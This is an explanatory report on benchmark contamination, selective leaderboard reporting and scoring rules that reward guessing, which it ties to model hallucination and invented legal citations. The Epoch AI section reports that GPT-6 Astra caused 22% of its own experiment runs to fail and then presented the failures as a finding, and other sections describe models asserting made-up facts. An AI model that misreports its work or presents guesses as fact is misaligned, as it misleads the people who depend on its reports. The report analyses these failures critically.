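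People wrote all the new problems without help from language models. The team told each writer how many steps a solution should take and supplied three old problems of about that length as examples. Other people then solved every problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded any problem where their answer differed from the intended one. After further checks, 1,205 of the 2,108 problems remained. The team called this set GSM1k and kept it private.

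The drop in scores doesn't seem to be due to the new problems being harder. When people saw four old problems and one new one, they picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, barely more than the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 old problems or 4.36 new ones, so the new set was, if anything, slightly easier.

The largest drops in score on the new problems were about 8%. Nearly all the models in two families, Phi and Mistral, did worse on them. Models more likely to generate the old questions tended to show larger drops, which suggests that they had partly memorised the test. But the leading models of the time, including those from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, showed little or no drop. Even Phi-2, which lost 6%, solved more than half of the new problems, which it could not have seen.

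The leading developers may have removed test questions from their training data more carefully, or their models may have been good enough to solve the questions without remembering the answers. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the training data for just one model. If the second explanation is right, contamination distorts a score most when the questions are still hard for the model, because a model that can already solve a problem gains nothing from remembering the answer.

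### New numbers and irrelevant facts

Altering old questions is an easier way to make new ones. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates with blanks for the names and numbers, then generated 50 versions of each. Of 25 models, 21 did better on the originals than on a typical set of altered versions. Changing the names affected scores less than changing the numbers.

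Contamination could explain this, as the team suggests. But every model answered the same 100 originals, so the 21 results are not independent. If those originals happened to be slightly easier than the altered versions, most models would show a drop even if they had never seen the originals. GPT-4o's drop was negligible, which is consistent with the GSM1k result for leading models.

The team also stressed how much scores varied between the 50 sets. One model's best set was more than 12 points above its worst, and another's was about 15 points above. A model with an independent 80% chance of answering each question correctly would show a larger gap, about 18 points, across 50 sets of 100 questions. The variation shows that these models were unreliable on problems they could sometimes solve, which was already clear from their average scores.

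The most striking result came from adding a fact that sounds relevant but doesn't change the answer. A problem about how many books a shop sold might mention that six of them had torn covers. Such additions cut accuracy by up to 65%, and showing a model several worked examples of the same question did not prevent the errors. Mirzadeh and colleagues suspected that models were copying patterns of reasoning from their training data and could not reason logically. The result does show that the models were easy to distract, but people are too. More than a quarter of the 10,000 people in the car wash poll chose to walk.

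Neither study included a model newer than o1-preview, from September 2024. The best models of late 2026 solve far harder mathematics, so new numbers in a school problem are unlikely to cause them to fail. But an eye-catching detail could still mislead a strong model in July 2026, when GPT-5.4 chose wrongly in about half of the CORE-100 questions most like the car wash riddle. Those questions concern everyday plans rather than arithmetic, so they don't show how current models would score on GSM-Symbolic.

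### Practice on the same kind of question

A developer can raise a model's score without training the model on any of the test questions, by using knowledge of what the test looks like. For instance, the developer might add thousands of multiple-choice questions to the pre-training data. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) introduced the term "training on the test task" for this practice in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. They don't regard it as cheating, but they show that it can make comparisons between models misleading.

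They tested 56 base models on GSM8K and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. They divided the models at November 2023, roughly when developers' reports began to mention this sort of practice, and fitted this formula:

accuracy = guessing rate + α × max(0, log(compute) − threshold) + θ × newer

Here "compute" is the amount of pre-training computation, and "newer" is 1 for a model from after November 2023 and 0 for an older one. The number θ is therefore the newer models' advantage over older ones with the same amount of computation. It was 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

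The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same data before testing it again. For MMLU, they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K, about 600,000 maths problems. The older models improved much more than the newer ones, and θ became too small to distinguish from zero. The original gap also reappeared when the researchers compared fine-tuned older models with older models that had not been fine-tuned.

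A further experiment helps distinguish the effects of practice from those of remembered answers. HellaSwag is a commonsense test in which a model picks the right ending to a passage. Testers normally check which ending the model gives the highest probability, and newer models had no clear advantage in that format. When the researchers presented the same questions as multiple choice, with four lettered options, the newer models scored higher than the older ones. Remembered answers are a poor explanation for this difference, because the questions were the same in both formats.

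A model that has practised school maths does get better at it, and can solve more new problems too, as GSM1k showed. But if it outscores an unpractised model on school maths, that doesn't mean it will also be better at tasks neither has practised. The study compared models trained with equal computation, so it leaves out whatever developers gained by training with more. Outsiders can seldom repeat this experiment on the leading models, because they would need to fine-tune them all in the same way.

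### Publishing the best of many attempts

Selective reporting means publishing favourable results and keeping the others private. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found a large example at Chatbot Arena, a website that rates models by having visitors ask a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site let a few companies test many versions privately and make only the best one public. Meta had 27 private versions on the site in a single month before it released Llama 4.

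Picking the best of 27 versions lets luck raise the published rating, as it does when choosing among candidate models before release. If luck typically moves a rating up or down by 10 points, the highest of 27 equally good versions will be rated about 20 points too high on average, while a rival that submits one model gets no such bonus. Some versions are better than others, so part of the winner's lead is real, but readers can't tell how much without seeing the other 26 ratings. The site also didn't guarantee that the version it ranked was the one customers could use.

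Companies with many models on the site also collected more of its visitors' questions, which they could use for training. OpenAI and Google each received about a fifth of all the data, while 83 models with downloadable weights together accounted for less than a third. To test how much this could help, Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning mix from zero to 70%. Its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%.

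Many of the researchers worked for Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard and believed that the site showed them too rarely. The researchers disclose this interest in the paper. Their main proposals are still easy to defend: the site should publish every score, including those of private versions, and set a public limit on how many versions a company can test at once.

### When the test is wrong

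SWE-bench Verified was for a time the standard test of whether a model can fix real software. It has 500 tasks, each made from a reported problem in an open-source program and the change that fixed it. The model is given the report and the code, and it solves the task if its change passes hidden tests. OpenAI helped create this version in 2024 by having engineers remove faulty tasks from an older version.

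In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and urged other developers to stop too. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives faulty tasks as one reason. Engineers examined 138 tasks that o3 often failed and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Many of the hidden tests required details that the bug report never mentioned, such as a particular name for a new function.

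The second reason was contamination. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three models over 15 turns to test what they had memorised. All three could reproduce the exact fix or the wording of some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash could do this when given only a task's identification number.

A test that rejects correct answers would normally make scores too low. Contamination can reverse this, because a model that remembers the original program may know details that the tests check but the task description omits. In one task, the hidden tests required an option that the description did not, and GPT-5.2 correctly recalled it from the program's release history. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For comparison, the best score on the benchmark had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in the previous six months, a gain of 30 tasks. The two figures concern different sets of tasks, but they show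 that remembered details could easily have produced a gain of that size.

The Decoder suggested that OpenAI might also have had a strategic motive, since a contaminated benchmark can make rivals' models look better. That is possible, but OpenAI's evidence included its own model.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later withdrew that advice as well. By then the best pass rate on it had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken.

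| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-Bench Pro, public part |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 500 | 731 |
| Tasks examined closely | 138 that o3 often failed | 286 that an automatic filter flagged |
| Tasks with serious faults | About 82, or 16% of the whole set | 200 to 249, or 27% to 34% |
| Best score at the time | 80.9% | 80.3% |

The faults in SWE-Bench Pro cannot explain the whole rise. By the higher count of broken tasks, 65.9% of the tasks are sound. At the start, models passed 23.3% of all tasks, so even if every pass was on a sound task, they solved at most about 35% of the sound ones. At the end, they passed 80.3%, so even if they passed every broken task, they solved at least 70% of the sound ones. Success on sound tasks therefore at least roughly doubled. Some of that gain could still come from practice or contamination, although OpenAI found contamination to be rarer and milder than in the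 older benchmark.

Other benchmarks have faults too. The research group Epoch AI reviewed eight, approving one and judging three to be flawed (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, October 2026). It could not reach a verdict on the other four because too little information about them was public.

### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI also tested models on its own staff's work, which is hard to practise for. In the first round, in October 2026, six models attempted 11 tasks, such as designing a graphic, writing a short research report and planning an experiment. Each model had its own workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee would get. Each had one attempt per task and no human help.

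In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), people at Epoch graded the models' work against a list of requirements for each task. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%. A score of 65% means that the work met about two-thirds of the requirements, but an editor would still have rejected it or sent it back, so it does not mean that a model can do 65% of the job.

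GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and set their word limit so low that 22% of the runs could not produce an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. Fable 5.1 produced a chart too crowded to read easily, even though it had many examples of Epoch's style to copy.

In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six newer models. None met the standard that Epoch expects of its staff on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, yet the two were roughly tied at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

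GPT-6.2 Astra scored about five points higher on the index than GPT-6 Astra did in October, but its average on Epoch's work was the same 65%. Anthropic's model improved on both measures. If Epoch kept its tasks and grading the same, OpenAI's improvement on benchmarks did not carry over to this work.

With 11 equally weighted tasks and a single attempt at each, turning one complete failure into a complete success would raise the average by nine points. Epoch had also removed a basic chart-making task from the list because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. The finding that "no task met the standard" therefore leaves out at least one success.

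Another new test gave a different ranking. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 new tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law and finance, but called it bad at software engineering. Epoch's result shows that two models with the same index score can differ a lot on a particular job, but it doesn't prove that Fable 5.2 is better at work in general.

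### Evidence that much of the improvement is real

The same few models lead in several fields, which we would have no particular reason to expect if scores rose only because of leaked questions or lucky attempts. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra set a record on Epoch's mathematics index and was three points behind Fable 5.1 on its software index. The size of the gains is less consistent. Astra beat GPT-5.6 Sol by 55 points on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard software, but OpenAI reported a lead of only about 7 points on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use.

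A company could practise for every well-known benchmark at once, so gains on new or private material are better evidence. Epoch's researchers had models play Slay the Spire, a strategy game that is nearly ten years old. In six months the best models went from struggling to finish it to winning over 90% of games at the basic difficulty. Because the models might have read years of advice about the game, the researchers also tested them on its 2026 sequel. GPT-6 Astra won 35% of games at the sequel's hardest setting, compared with 17% in the original. Mantell and Stewart note that old advice can't be the only reason for Astra's success, though the higher win rate doesn't show that it plays the sequel better, because the sequel's hardest setting is easier.

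Astra's large lead over GPT-5.6 Sol on the private version of ExploitBench supports the same conclusion. OpenAI built that version because models might have seen the older software flaws in training.

People judge the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, so a faulty automatic test cannot explain the rise in scores. But part of the rise may come from better software around the models rather than from the models. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that when Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8%, the testers had also improved that software. The published figures don't separate the two effects.

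The evidence of improvement that is hardest to dismiss comes from problems nobody had solved. Linford (2026) reported in *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* that physicists appointed by OpenAI had affirmed, in November 2026, the computer-checked version of its AI's proof about Yang–Mills theory, which is part of the mathematics behind particle physics. That month, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Anthropic's model had solved two open problems in theoretical physics. Epoch AI now has a benchmark of unsolved research problems in mathematics, which it discusses in *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*

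A model that produces a new proof cannot have memorised it, and lenient marking is not a concern when a computer checks every step. A company may hide the success rate by not reporting the problems its model failed to solve, but the proofs the model did find are still correct. These results show that models do more than repeat answers they have seen. They are much weaker evidence about ordinary work, where the same generation of models still produced crowded charts and misread a failed experiment.

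### Checks for a reader

New questions are the most useful check, because they rule out remembered answers, though not practice on similar ones. A reader who sees a higher score can ask:

- Did the model also improve on questions that people wrote after its training, or that they kept private?
- Does it still succeed when the names, numbers and irrelevant details change, and when one changed fact makes a different answer right?
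- Did the old and new models have the same tools, software and time to reason?
- How many versions did the company test, and did it publish all their scores?
- Has anyone checked the marking, especially on the questions that models fail?
- Did scores also rise on unrelated tests that the company doesn't advertise?
- Would someone who does this work for a living accept the result?

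## Hallucination and the scoring rules that reward guessing

In June 2023 a federal judge in New York ordered two lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000 after they filed a brief citing six court cases that ChatGPT had made up. Newspapers around the world covered the story, so AI companies knew about the problem by then. More than two years later, courts were finding invented citations more often than ever, although models had become far better at mathematics, planning and programming.

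A hallucination is a plausible but false statement that a model presents as fact, such as an invented court case. Few failures have had more publicity or lasted longer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, explains that hallucinations arise because training on text makes some false statements unavoidable at first. It attributes their persistence to the benchmarks that developers use to compare models, which reward guessing and so give developers a reason not to train the habit away.

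### Why training on text produces false statements

The team asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. The model would hardly ever misspell "birthday", although it learned spelling and birthdays from the same sort of text. Spelling follows recurring patterns, but no pattern links a person's name to their birthday. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a blog post about the paper, compares this to working out a pet's birthday from its photograph, which no program could learn to do from any number of photographs.

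To make the argument precise, Kalai and colleagues compare writing true statements with judging whether statements are true. Imagine a quiz in which half the statements are true and half are random falsehoods. A language model can take the quiz if the examiner counts a statement as "judged true" whenever the model gives it more than a certain probability. The team proved that

share of output that is false ≥ 2 × share of quiz statements misjudged − two corrections

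So if a model misjudges 10% of the quiz statements and the corrections are small, at least about 20% of its output will be false. The rate doubles because the quiz is an even mix of true and false statements. The first correction is small when there are many more wrong answers than right ones, as with birthdays, where each person has one correct date and 364 wrong ones. The second is small when the model is calibrated, which roughly means that its probabilities match how often things occur in the text. Pre-training pushes a model towards calibration, because a badly calibrated model could predict its training text better by adjusting its probabilities.

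Similar reasoning gives a minimum error rate for facts without any pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The idea goes back to Alan Turing. A butterfly collector who has caught many species exactly once has probably missed many others, and a text that mentions many birthdays only once probably leaves many others out.

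This minimum applies only to a base model, which is trained to imitate text. A program that looked up answers in a database and said "I don't know" when it found none would never hallucinate, though it would predict text very badly. Later training can therefore remove errors that pre-training makes unavoidable.

The theory explains invented references less convincingly. A published article usually appears in many places, such as its author's web page and other articles' reference lists, so few should appear only once. Yet models became notorious for inventing references. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the Nature version of their paper, and suggest that a neural network may store titles less reliably than a database does. This is a guess, but the theory may fit the lawyers' problem better,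 because obscure court rulings may appear in fewer places than scientific articles do.

### Why benchmarks favour guessing

After pre-training, developers can teach a model to abstain, or decline to answer. But most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, so abstaining is never the model's best choice, whatever probabilities it assigns to the possible answers. If a model has no information about someone's birthday, guessing September 10 gives it a 1 in 365 chance of a point, while abstaining gives it none. Guessing blindly on 100 multiple-choice questions with four options each earns about 25 points.

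Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks from popular leaderboards, and nine gave no credit for abstaining. In the tenth, WildBench, a language model grades replies from 1 to 10. The grading instructions suggest that "I don't know" would score 3 or 4, because it doesn't help the user, while a fair answer with some invented facts would score 5 or 6.

This may be why publicity has worked less well on hallucination than on other failures. The team contrasts hallucination with some models' habit of starting replies with "Certainly". A company can deal with that habit by adding one test, because dropping the word doesn't lower a model's score on any other test. But a model that abstains more often loses points on nearly every benchmark its developer advertises, and one more hallucination test, however good, would have to outweigh all of those losses.

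### A penalty that makes "I don't know" worthwhile

The team's remedy is to take points off for wrong answers and to tell the model how many. Let t be the confidence above which the model ought to answer. A right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t ÷ (1 − t). If the model has a probability p of being right, answering earns on average

p − (1 − p) × t ÷ (1 − t)

This is above zero exactly when p × (1 − t) is greater than (1 − p) × t, which simplifies to p > t. So answering raises the model's expected score only when its confidence is above t.

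For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75 ÷ 0.25 = 3 points. A model that is 80% sure can expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points from answering, so it should answer. At 70% it can expect 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so it should abstain. At exactly 75% both choices are worth nothing. (The 2025 paper misprints this penalty as 2.)

| Answer only above | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score if 60% sure | If 80% sure | If 95% sure |
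|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 75% | 3 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 9 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

Penalties for wrong answers are not new, and the American SAT used to have one. Kalai and colleagues' new idea is to state the penalty in the question, which they call an open rubric. If the penalty is hidden, a developer has to guess how cautious the model should be, and no single level of caution suits every test. Stating it lets the same model guess when wrong answers carry no penalty and hold back when the penalty is high. The team also wants developers to add these instructions to benchmarks already in use instead of building more tests for hallucination.

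### Two OpenAI models on the same questions

SimpleQA is a set of 4,326 short factual questions, such as which years a certain Mexican politician was vice president. OpenAI used it to compare an older small model, o4-mini, with a newer one, gpt-5-thinking-mini. The scores in the lower half of this table come from applying different penalties to OpenAI's figures.

| | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
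|---|---|---|
| Right | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| Abstained | 1% | 52% |
| Score with no penalty | 24 | 22 |
| Score with a penalty of 1 | −51 | −4 |
| Score with a penalty of 3 | −201 | −56 |

An ordinary leaderboard would rank o4-mini higher, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers. With a penalty of even 1 point for each wrong answer, the newer model is far ahead. But more than half of the answers it gave were still wrong (26 out of 48), so with that penalty both models would score below 0, the score for a model that always abstained.

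The newer model knew at least as much as the older one, despite its abstentions. When Kalai and colleagues repeated the comparison for the Nature version, GPT-5-mini got 16.0% of questions right and o4-mini 20.6%. They then told the models that only right answers would count and that they should guess if unsure. GPT-5-mini now got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%. GPT-5-mini's abstentions fell from 63.2% to 1.5%, but its right answers rose by only 5.8 points, while its wrong answers rose by 55.9. Fewer than one in ten of its extra answers were right, so abstaining had been sensible.

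A setback from April 2025 shows the same trade-off in the other direction. OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini reported results on PersonQA, a set of questions about public figures. O3 hallucinated on 33% of them, about twice the 16% of the older o1, and o4-mini on 48%. But o3 also gave more right answers than o1, 59% against 47%. OpenAI attributed this to o3 making more claims overall, both true and false. Whether o3 was a step backwards depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. If all these figures are shares of the full set of questions, o1 left 37% unanswered and o3 only 8%. O3 then scores 12 points higher than o1 with no penalty, but 5 points lower (26 against 31) if a wrong answer subtracts as much as a right answer adds.

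OpenAI's own example also counts somewhat against its theory. The company released gpt-5-thinking-mini even though it scored lower on accuracy than its predecessor, so a company can resist the pressure from leaderboards. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI when they wrote the 2025 paper. Blaming the design of everyone's tests is convenient for a company whose models hallucinate, but that doesn't make the arithmetic wrong.

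### Stating the penalty to newer models

The Nature version reports tests of four stronger models on SimpleQA, with and without a safeguard. The model answers each question twice, judges whether its two answers agree, and abstains if they don't. Ordinary scoring makes a model look worse with this safeguard, because it discards some right answers along with the wrong ones. The last two columns give the scores when the question stated a penalty equivalent to 1 point.

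| | Accuracy, no safeguard | Accuracy, with safeguard | Score with stated penalty, no safeguard | Same, with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 61 | 46 | 55 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 42 | 18 | 30 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 36 | 22 | 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 34 | 14 | 17 |

For all four models, a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the safeguard, while one who looked at the penalised score would adopt it. The models also adjusted when the question stated the penalty. Without the safeguard, Grok 4 scored 2 when the penalty was hidden and 22 when it was stated. But the adjustment was far too small. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models had negative scores without the safeguard, so they would have done better by never answering.

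Most of the case for the safeguard comes from the penalty itself. With a hidden penalty of 1, the safeguard already came out ahead for every model. The team also reports that it helped when the stated penalty was zero, but for that test they had changed the safeguard so that the model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.

The experiment shows that a different scoring rule would favour a known technique. It doesn't show that companies would then adopt the technique, or that a model trained under the new rule would hallucinate less in ordinary use. Kalai and colleagues mention a related difficulty. Real users rarely specify how confident a model should be before answering, so a model that abstains when unsure if the question states a penalty for errors may go back to guessing when no penalty is stated. Their three categories (right, wrong and abstained) also treat a slightly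 wrong date the same as an invented weight limit for a lift.

### Other explanations for the habit

User ratings might reward guessing, as benchmarks can. The ratings that made GPT-4o more flattering in 2025 might also favour confident answers, and changing a leaderboard would not affect that.

In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause inside ten small models, using question sets that included unanswerable questions. Just before a model wrote its first word, they measured whether it leaned towards answering or abstaining. Given one answerable and one unanswerable question, this measure distinguished between them 81% of the time on average, so the models had some information about whether they could answer. Yet they still leaned towards answering on 27% of the unanswerable questions.

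Nguyen and colleagues traced each model's decision to answer or abstain to a small share of the components they examined, typically about 5%. Components in the earlier layers pushed the model towards answering, and those in later layers pushed it towards abstaining, often too weakly. When the researchers trained a small separate program to use these components to decide whether to abstain, it chose correctly 12.2 percentage points more often than the model did.

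This is compatible with Kalai and colleagues' account, because years of rewarding guesses could produce such an imbalance. Nguyen and colleagues didn't compare models trained under different scoring rules, so they can't say what caused it. Their questions were also deliberately unanswerable, for instance because a necessary document had been removed. Models may find it harder to recognise that they can't answer a question when the answer exists but they never learned it, as with a person's birthday.

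A more basic objection is that hallucination is mathematically inevitable, so no scoring rule can eliminate it. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, argue this by diagonalisation. They list every possible model, pair each with a question, and define the correct answer as something other than the model's answer, so every model on the list is wrong about something. They also point out that no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop running.

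OpenAI says hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain. Both sides can be right, since they treat abstention differently. In the proof about computer programs, the model has to answer yes or no. Mohsin and colleagues recognise that a model could refuse such a question, but they count refusal as another kind of failure, incompleteness. Their result therefore rules out a model that answers everything correctly, but not one that abstains whenever it would be wrong. The result also can't be used to predict how often a model will invent a court case, because the diagonal questions are artificial. Mohsin and colleagues agree with OpenAI that benchmarks which treat uncertainty as a wrong answer are one cause of hallucination.

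### A benchmark that takes points off

In November 2025, two months after the paper on hallucination, the testing company Artificial Analysis published a benchmark that follows much of its advice. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe 6,000 questions on 42 subjects from law to software. One asks which county contained the farm at issue in an Arkansas court case of 1963. GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, and the team filtered them to be hard for the leading models of the time. The models could not search the web, and the instructions told them that admitting ignorance was better than giving a wrong answer. The score is

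100 × (right answers − wrong answers) ÷ all questions

A wrong answer therefore loses as many points as a right one gains, which corresponds to t = 0.5. The instructions don't state that penalty, so this only partly tests the remedy.

When the benchmark came out, only three of 36 models scored above zero. The best, Claude Opus 4.1, scored 4.8. A model that abstained from every question would have come fourth. Jackson and colleagues list this as a weakness of their scoring, but it is at least as much a result of the models' poor performance.

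The current results page for Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* ranks Claude Fable 5.2 first, with a score of 67 at its highest setting. Some of the figures below are calculated from the published ones, so they may be off by about a point.

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partly right | Score | Wrong, as a share of questions it did not get right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high setting (2025) | 39% | 49% | 12% | −10 | 81% |
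| Claude Haiku 4.5 (2025) | 16% | 22% | 62% | −6 | 26% |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 39% | 39% | 22% | Just above 0 | 64% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (2025) | 36% | 31% | 33% | 4.8 | 48% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (2026, v1.1) | 79% | 12% | 9% | 67 | 57% |

The first four models took the original test and Fable 5.2 took version 1.1, so the scores are not strictly comparable. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy. The new version has 3,000 questions, half as many as before, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The change lowered most models' scores, so the rise from 4.8 to 67 probably looks smaller than it was. The company also upgraded some of its grading models in August 2026, which it says raised scores on its main index slightly (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Even if the upgrade affected this benchmark, it couldn't account for 62 points.

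### Two ways to state a hallucination rate

Fable 5.2 got 79% of the questions right and scored 67, so 79 − 67 = 12% of all its answers were wrong. Of the 21% of questions it didn't get right, it gave wrong answers to 12 ÷ 21 = 57%. A journalist could truthfully write either that the model is wrong about one hard question in eight or that, when it fails to give the right answer, it usually gives a false one. Artificial Analysis uses the 57% figure as the model's hallucination rate.

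The share of questions answered wrongly and the hallucination rate can move in opposite directions. Between Claude Opus 4.1 and Fable 5.2, wrong answers fell from 31% to 12% of all questions, while the hallucination rate rose from 48% to 57%. Fable 5.2 gives fewer wrong answers because it gets many more questions right. At the older model's hallucination rate, it would have answered about 10% of all questions wrongly rather than 12%. The comparison isn't exact, since the questions Fable 5.2 misses are presumably harder than most of those Opus 4.1 missed. The leading score has risen a lot, but there is no sign that the leading model is more likely to decline a question when it doesn't know the answer.

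Other models do decline to answer instead of guessing. Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon both have hallucination rates of just 4%. That rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right, so each model answered at most 4% of all questions wrongly, a third of Fable 5.2's share. Fable's three highest settings take the first three places, and the lowest of them scores 64, so Gemini 4 Carbon can't have got more than about 65% right.

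Which model is better depends on how much harm a mistake does. If Gemini 4 Carbon got 60% right, about 1.6% of its answers would be wrong. With the benchmark's penalty of 1 per wrong answer, it would score about 58, below Fable 5.2's 67. With a penalty of 3, Gemini would score about 55 and Fable 43. A quiz team would do better with Fable, but someone who needs the dose of an unfamiliar drug might prefer Gemini because it declines to answer more often.

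A small model can be cautious too. LFM3-1.7B, which is tiny by current standards, has the third-lowest hallucination rate, at 8%. This supports OpenAI's 2025 point that recognising one's limits can take less ability than answering correctly. A model that has learned no Māori can easily decline a question in Māori, but one that has learned a little must work out whether that is enough to answer.

### Whether the benchmark caused the improvement

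Artificial Analysis published 600 of the original questions to help companies develop more factual models, and the companies could have trained on those questions. If that had inflated the scores, models should do better on the public questions than on the private ones. Across 86 models in October 2026, scores were on average 0.2 points lower on the public questions. This rules out a large gain from memorised answers, but a company could still have trained its models on new questions of the same kind.

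Companies had a reason to care about AA-Omniscience because it became part of its maker's main ranking, the Intelligence Index. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports that version 4.0 of the index added the benchmark and dropped three older tests. This was close to what Kalai and colleagues had asked for, a penalty for guessing in a ranking that people already followed. In the current index, accuracy on the benchmark counts for 10% and avoiding hallucination for 5%.

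Under those weights, a model can lose points by getting one more question right. A model like Fable 5.2, with 79 right answers, 12 wrong and 9 abstentions out of 100, earns 7.9 points for accuracy and 5 × (1 − 12/21) = 2.14 for avoiding hallucination, or 10.04 in total. If it correctly answered one of the nine questions it had skipped, it would earn 8.0 and 5 × (1 − 12/20) = 2.0, or 10.00. Its score would fall slightly even though it made no additional mistakes, because the hallucination rate divides the same 12 wrong answers by the number of questions it did not get right, which would drop from 21 to 20.

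The timing gives mixed evidence about cause. Scores climbed quickly after the launch, and by April 2026 a score of about 26 ranked second among 367 entries, according to a newsletter by Doroshenko. But some models were already cautious. Anthropic's models had the three lowest hallucination rates on the day the benchmark came out, and gpt-5-thinking-mini was declining to answer half of SimpleQA's questions before Kalai and colleagues published their proposal.

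The two routes to a better score also point to different causes. Fable 5.2's higher score came from greater knowledge, which Anthropic would have wanted whatever the scoring rule. Google's models hallucinated less, which is the change the remedy should produce. In November 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro's hallucination rate was more than three times that of Claude Haiku 4.5, so roughly 80% or higher, and a year later two Gemini 4 models were at 4%. A drop that large is unlikely to be a side effect of greater knowledge, so Google must have trained for it somehow. The reason may have been the penalty, customer complaints or Google's own tests, and public scores can't show which. The benchmark seems mostly to have recorded a gain in knowledge at the top of the table, but it could well have been one of the causes of Google's drop.

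### Invented citations in court

Better models do not always lead to fewer incidents. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about AI-invented material, mostly citations. The database passed 100 cases in May 2025 and had passed 500 by November. In between, OpenAI released GPT-5, which the company says hallucinates significantly less than earlier models.

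The number of incidents depends on more than the model:

incidents = filings written with AI × share with an invented citation × share that nobody checks

Suppose lawyers and people representing themselves write 100,000 filings with AI in one year, 4% contain an invented case, and nobody checks a quarter of those. That makes 1,000 incidents. The next year, better models cut the rate to 1%, but people write 600,000 filings. If a quarter of the bad ones still go unchecked, there are 1,500 incidents. If people check less because the models are usually right, and half go unchecked, there are 3,000.

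Charlotin's count can't show which of these numbers changed. It includes only cases where someone noticed the fabrication and a court mentioned it, and judges and opposing lawyers have had good reason to check more carefully since 2023. A decision may also come months after the filing, and whoever wrote the filing may have used an old or free model. So the rising count is no evidence that models were getting worse. It does show that forecasters shouldn't assume a failure will become rarer in the news just because they expect it to become rarer per answer.

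Wholly invented cases are also unusually easy to catch, because a program can look up whether a case exists. Law firms and courts could run that check on every filing without waiting for a model that never guesses. Catching a real case that doesn't support the lawyer's claim is harder, because somebody still has to read it.
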